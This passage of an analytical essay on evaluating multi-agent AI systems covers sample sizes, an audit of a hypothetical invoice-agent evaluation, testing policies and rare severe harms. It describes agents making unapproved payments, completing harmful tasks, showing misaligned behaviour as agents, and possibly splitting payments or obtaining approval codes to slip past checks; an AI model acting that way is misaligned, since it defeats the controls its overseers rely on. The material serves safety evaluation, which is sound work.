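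The figure of 3,854 is also correct only if the two systems are equally safe. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute for veterinary epidemiology, states that the required sample size rises sharply as the expected difference approaches the margin. If the team were truly one point less safe, the evaluator would need about 11,600 items per configuration.

An evaluator can reduce the cost by giving both configurations the same items. What matters then is how often the two verdicts on an item differ. Gringras found that they differed in 14.8% of comparisons. At that rate, the number of items would be

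0.148 × 2.926² / 0.02² ≈ 3,170,

with each item run in both configurations. If the verdicts differed on only 5% of items, about 1,070 would be enough. Asking only whether the team is less safe also helps. Ruling out a loss of two points, without ruling out a gain, takes about 2,780 independent items per configuration.

Running the same few items repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, because the results would be weak evidence about other items. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions. Repeating Gringras's study with 3,854 items for each of six models, four benchmarks and four configurations would take about 370,000 runs, almost six times as many as Gringras collected. For long agent tasks that use one million tokens per run, at €5 per million tokens, comparing two configurations on one benchmark would cost about €38,500.

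When failures are rare, evaluators need a narrower margin, which further increases the number of items they need to test. At 98% safety, a two-point margin takes about 840 items per configuration, while a more useful half-point margin takes about 13,400.

### An audit of one evaluation

Suppose a developer publishes a three-test evaluation of the invoice system, both as a single agent and as an orchestrator with four subagents.

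The approval test has 400 batches, each with one payment above €10,000. The single agent makes 40 unapproved payments and the team makes 48. The fraud quiz has 200 multiple-choice questions about suspicious emails. The single agent gets 180 right and the team gets 156. The misuse test has 100 tasks that ask the system to get a fake supplier paid. The single agent completes 34 of them and the team completes 28.

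The developer concludes that the team breaks the approval rule less often per agent, and that the two systems are equally safe because the difference in unapproved payments isn't statistically significant. The developer also concludes that the team is worse at spotting fraud and that the model's capability for misuse has fallen to 28%.

| Property | What the developer did | What the audit finds |
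|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Divided 48 violations by 5 agents × 400 batches, giving 2.4% | The same log gives 12% if the team counts as one agent |
| Idle agents | Used the same average | Five idle agents would lower it to 1.2% |
| Whole test items | Left the quiz's answer options out of the subagents' instructions | With the options restored, the team gets 184 of 200 right |
| Budgets | Gave the single agent five attempts of 1 million tokens per task and the team one attempt of 3 million | The single agent's first three attempts complete 30 tasks, against the team's 28 |
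| Capability bound | Replaced 34% with 28% | The bound should have stayed at 34% |
| Equal safety | Relied on a non-significant difference | The 90% interval for the difference in unapproved payments is −1.6 to +5.6 points |

The evaluation fails on all six properties. Counting violations per batch fixes the renaming and idle-agent problems, and gives violation rates of 10% for the single agent and 12% for the team. The team may be slightly more dangerous, but 400 batches are too few to tell. If the true difference is two points, no number of batches would justify claiming that the two systems are equivalent to within two points.

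With the options restored, the team also no longer scores worse than the single agent at spotting fraud on the quiz. It scores two points higher, with a 90% interval of −2.7 to +6.7. Pooling the approval test and the quiz would give 90.0% for the single agent and 89.3% for the team. That small gap looks reassuring only because the differences on the two tests are in opposite directions and almost cancel out.

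The developer should therefore publish the two payment rates with their intervals and drop the claims that the team is safer, equally safe or less capable of misuse. The audit requires new runs only to restore the quiz options, since everything else comes from the saved logs.

### Three testing policies

Developers and regulators could respond to these difficulties by testing every deployed configuration, testing the worst configuration in a stated family, or testing the model alone and relying on training whose effects hold across configurations.

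The best reason to test every deployed configuration is that results carry over poorly. Hagag and colleagues tested GPT-4o in a design where the orchestrator hands a single executor one action at a time. On browser tasks, this design completed 3% of harmful tasks, the lowest rate among the single agent and the six basic orchestrator designs. On coding tasks, it completed 25%, the second-highest rate. A company that chose this design for its browser results could find that it completes far more harmful tasks when used for coding.

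A company can test its own system with fewer items than the sample sizes above, which are for proving that two systems are equal. It only needs to know how often its own system fails. Estimating a safety rate of 90% to within two points, with 95% confidence, takes about 865 independent items, or about €4,300 at the prices above. The cost matters because companies change their prompts and tools constantly, and a model's developer never sees most of its customers' teams. A smaller test can still catch a large drop. Gringras calculates that 500 items per group give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 5.8 points from 90%.

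If evaluators know which configuration in a family is the least safe, they need to test only that one, because every other configuration is at least as safe. Testing the worst case makes sense for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker can choose the configuration. Gringras proposes a similar requirement for safety benchmarks, under which any model intended for use as an agent would be tested at least once with a scaffold that breaks up the question, as well as in the usual way without a scaffold.

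But the worst configuration for one test may be the best for another, as map-reduce was in Gringras's study, so an evaluator usually has to test much of the family of configurations to find its worst member. A good result doesn't cover configurations outside that family. For a propensity score, the worst configuration may be one that no customer would use.

Relying on the model's training is the only policy that could protect people who use configurations nobody has tested. Some evidence suggests that models differ in how stable they are across configurations. Gringras measured the gap between each model's scores in its best and worst configurations on each benchmark. The average gap was 6.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 27.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.4 also completed very few harmful tasks in the agent teams that Hagag and colleagues tested.

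However, Gringras could identify Gemini as stable only by testing it in several configurations. Gemini's average also leaves out the sycophancy benchmark, where scaffolds changed some other models' scores by more than 15 points. Gringras cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that safety training on chat-like prompts failed to prevent misaligned behaviour when the model worked as an agent. Evaluators also can't assume that newer models are stable, since the most capable model in Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis task had the largest gap between teams and single agents.

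For propensity scores, the strongest case is therefore for testing the system people deploy, and whoever assembles the team of subagents is best placed to do it. For capability thresholds, it makes more sense to search a broad range of configurations for the strongest one. Tests of the model alone are cheap enough to run on every new version and can reveal serious problems early, but they can't justify a claim about a team.

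### Rare, severe harms

None of these sample sizes is adequate for harms that are both rare and severe. Suppose a single agent leaks a customer database once in a million runs and a team leaks it once in a thousand. The team leaks it a thousand times as often, but the two rates differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a test with a two-point margin would treat the systems as equivalent.

Seeing no failures doesn't help much. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper 95% limit of roughly

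p = 3/n.

After 3,854 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,300. A company that processed a million batches could expect up to about 780 failures. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and those runs would have to resemble real use. They would reveal little about how the system handles an attacker who keeps changing the request until something works.

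Some of the missing evidence can come from capability tests. If the strongest team an evaluator can build fails at every step of an attack, even with a large budget, the model is unlikely to carry out that attack by accident. This argument doesn't help with harms that are easy to cause, such as deleting a database. AISI's results with larger budgets are also a reason to leave a wide safety margin.

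For those harms, the team's permissions matter more. The evaluator can work out what the agents' combined access would let them do, then check whether the software blocks the dangerous combinations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes approval checkpoints in the software that runs an agent's loop. If the bank refuses every payment above €10,000 without a code from the manager, an evaluator can attack that check directly instead of waiting for a rare mistake. The result covers any team that must pass the same check, as long as no agent can obtain the code or split a payment into smaller ones.

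Evaluators can also search for failures instead of sampling ordinary tasks. One confirmed leak proves that the team can fail in that way. If the search finds nothing, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the search was thorough. After deployment, near misses such as blocked payments and refused permissions are also useful evidence, because they are more common than actual losses and often have the same causes.

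Gringras left out weapons, hacking and deceptive alignment because testing them could reveal new methods of attack, but says extending the work to these harms is the highest priority. Until someone tests them, a small change in scores on Gringras's four benchmarks is little evidence that splitting a system leaves its most severe risks unchanged.
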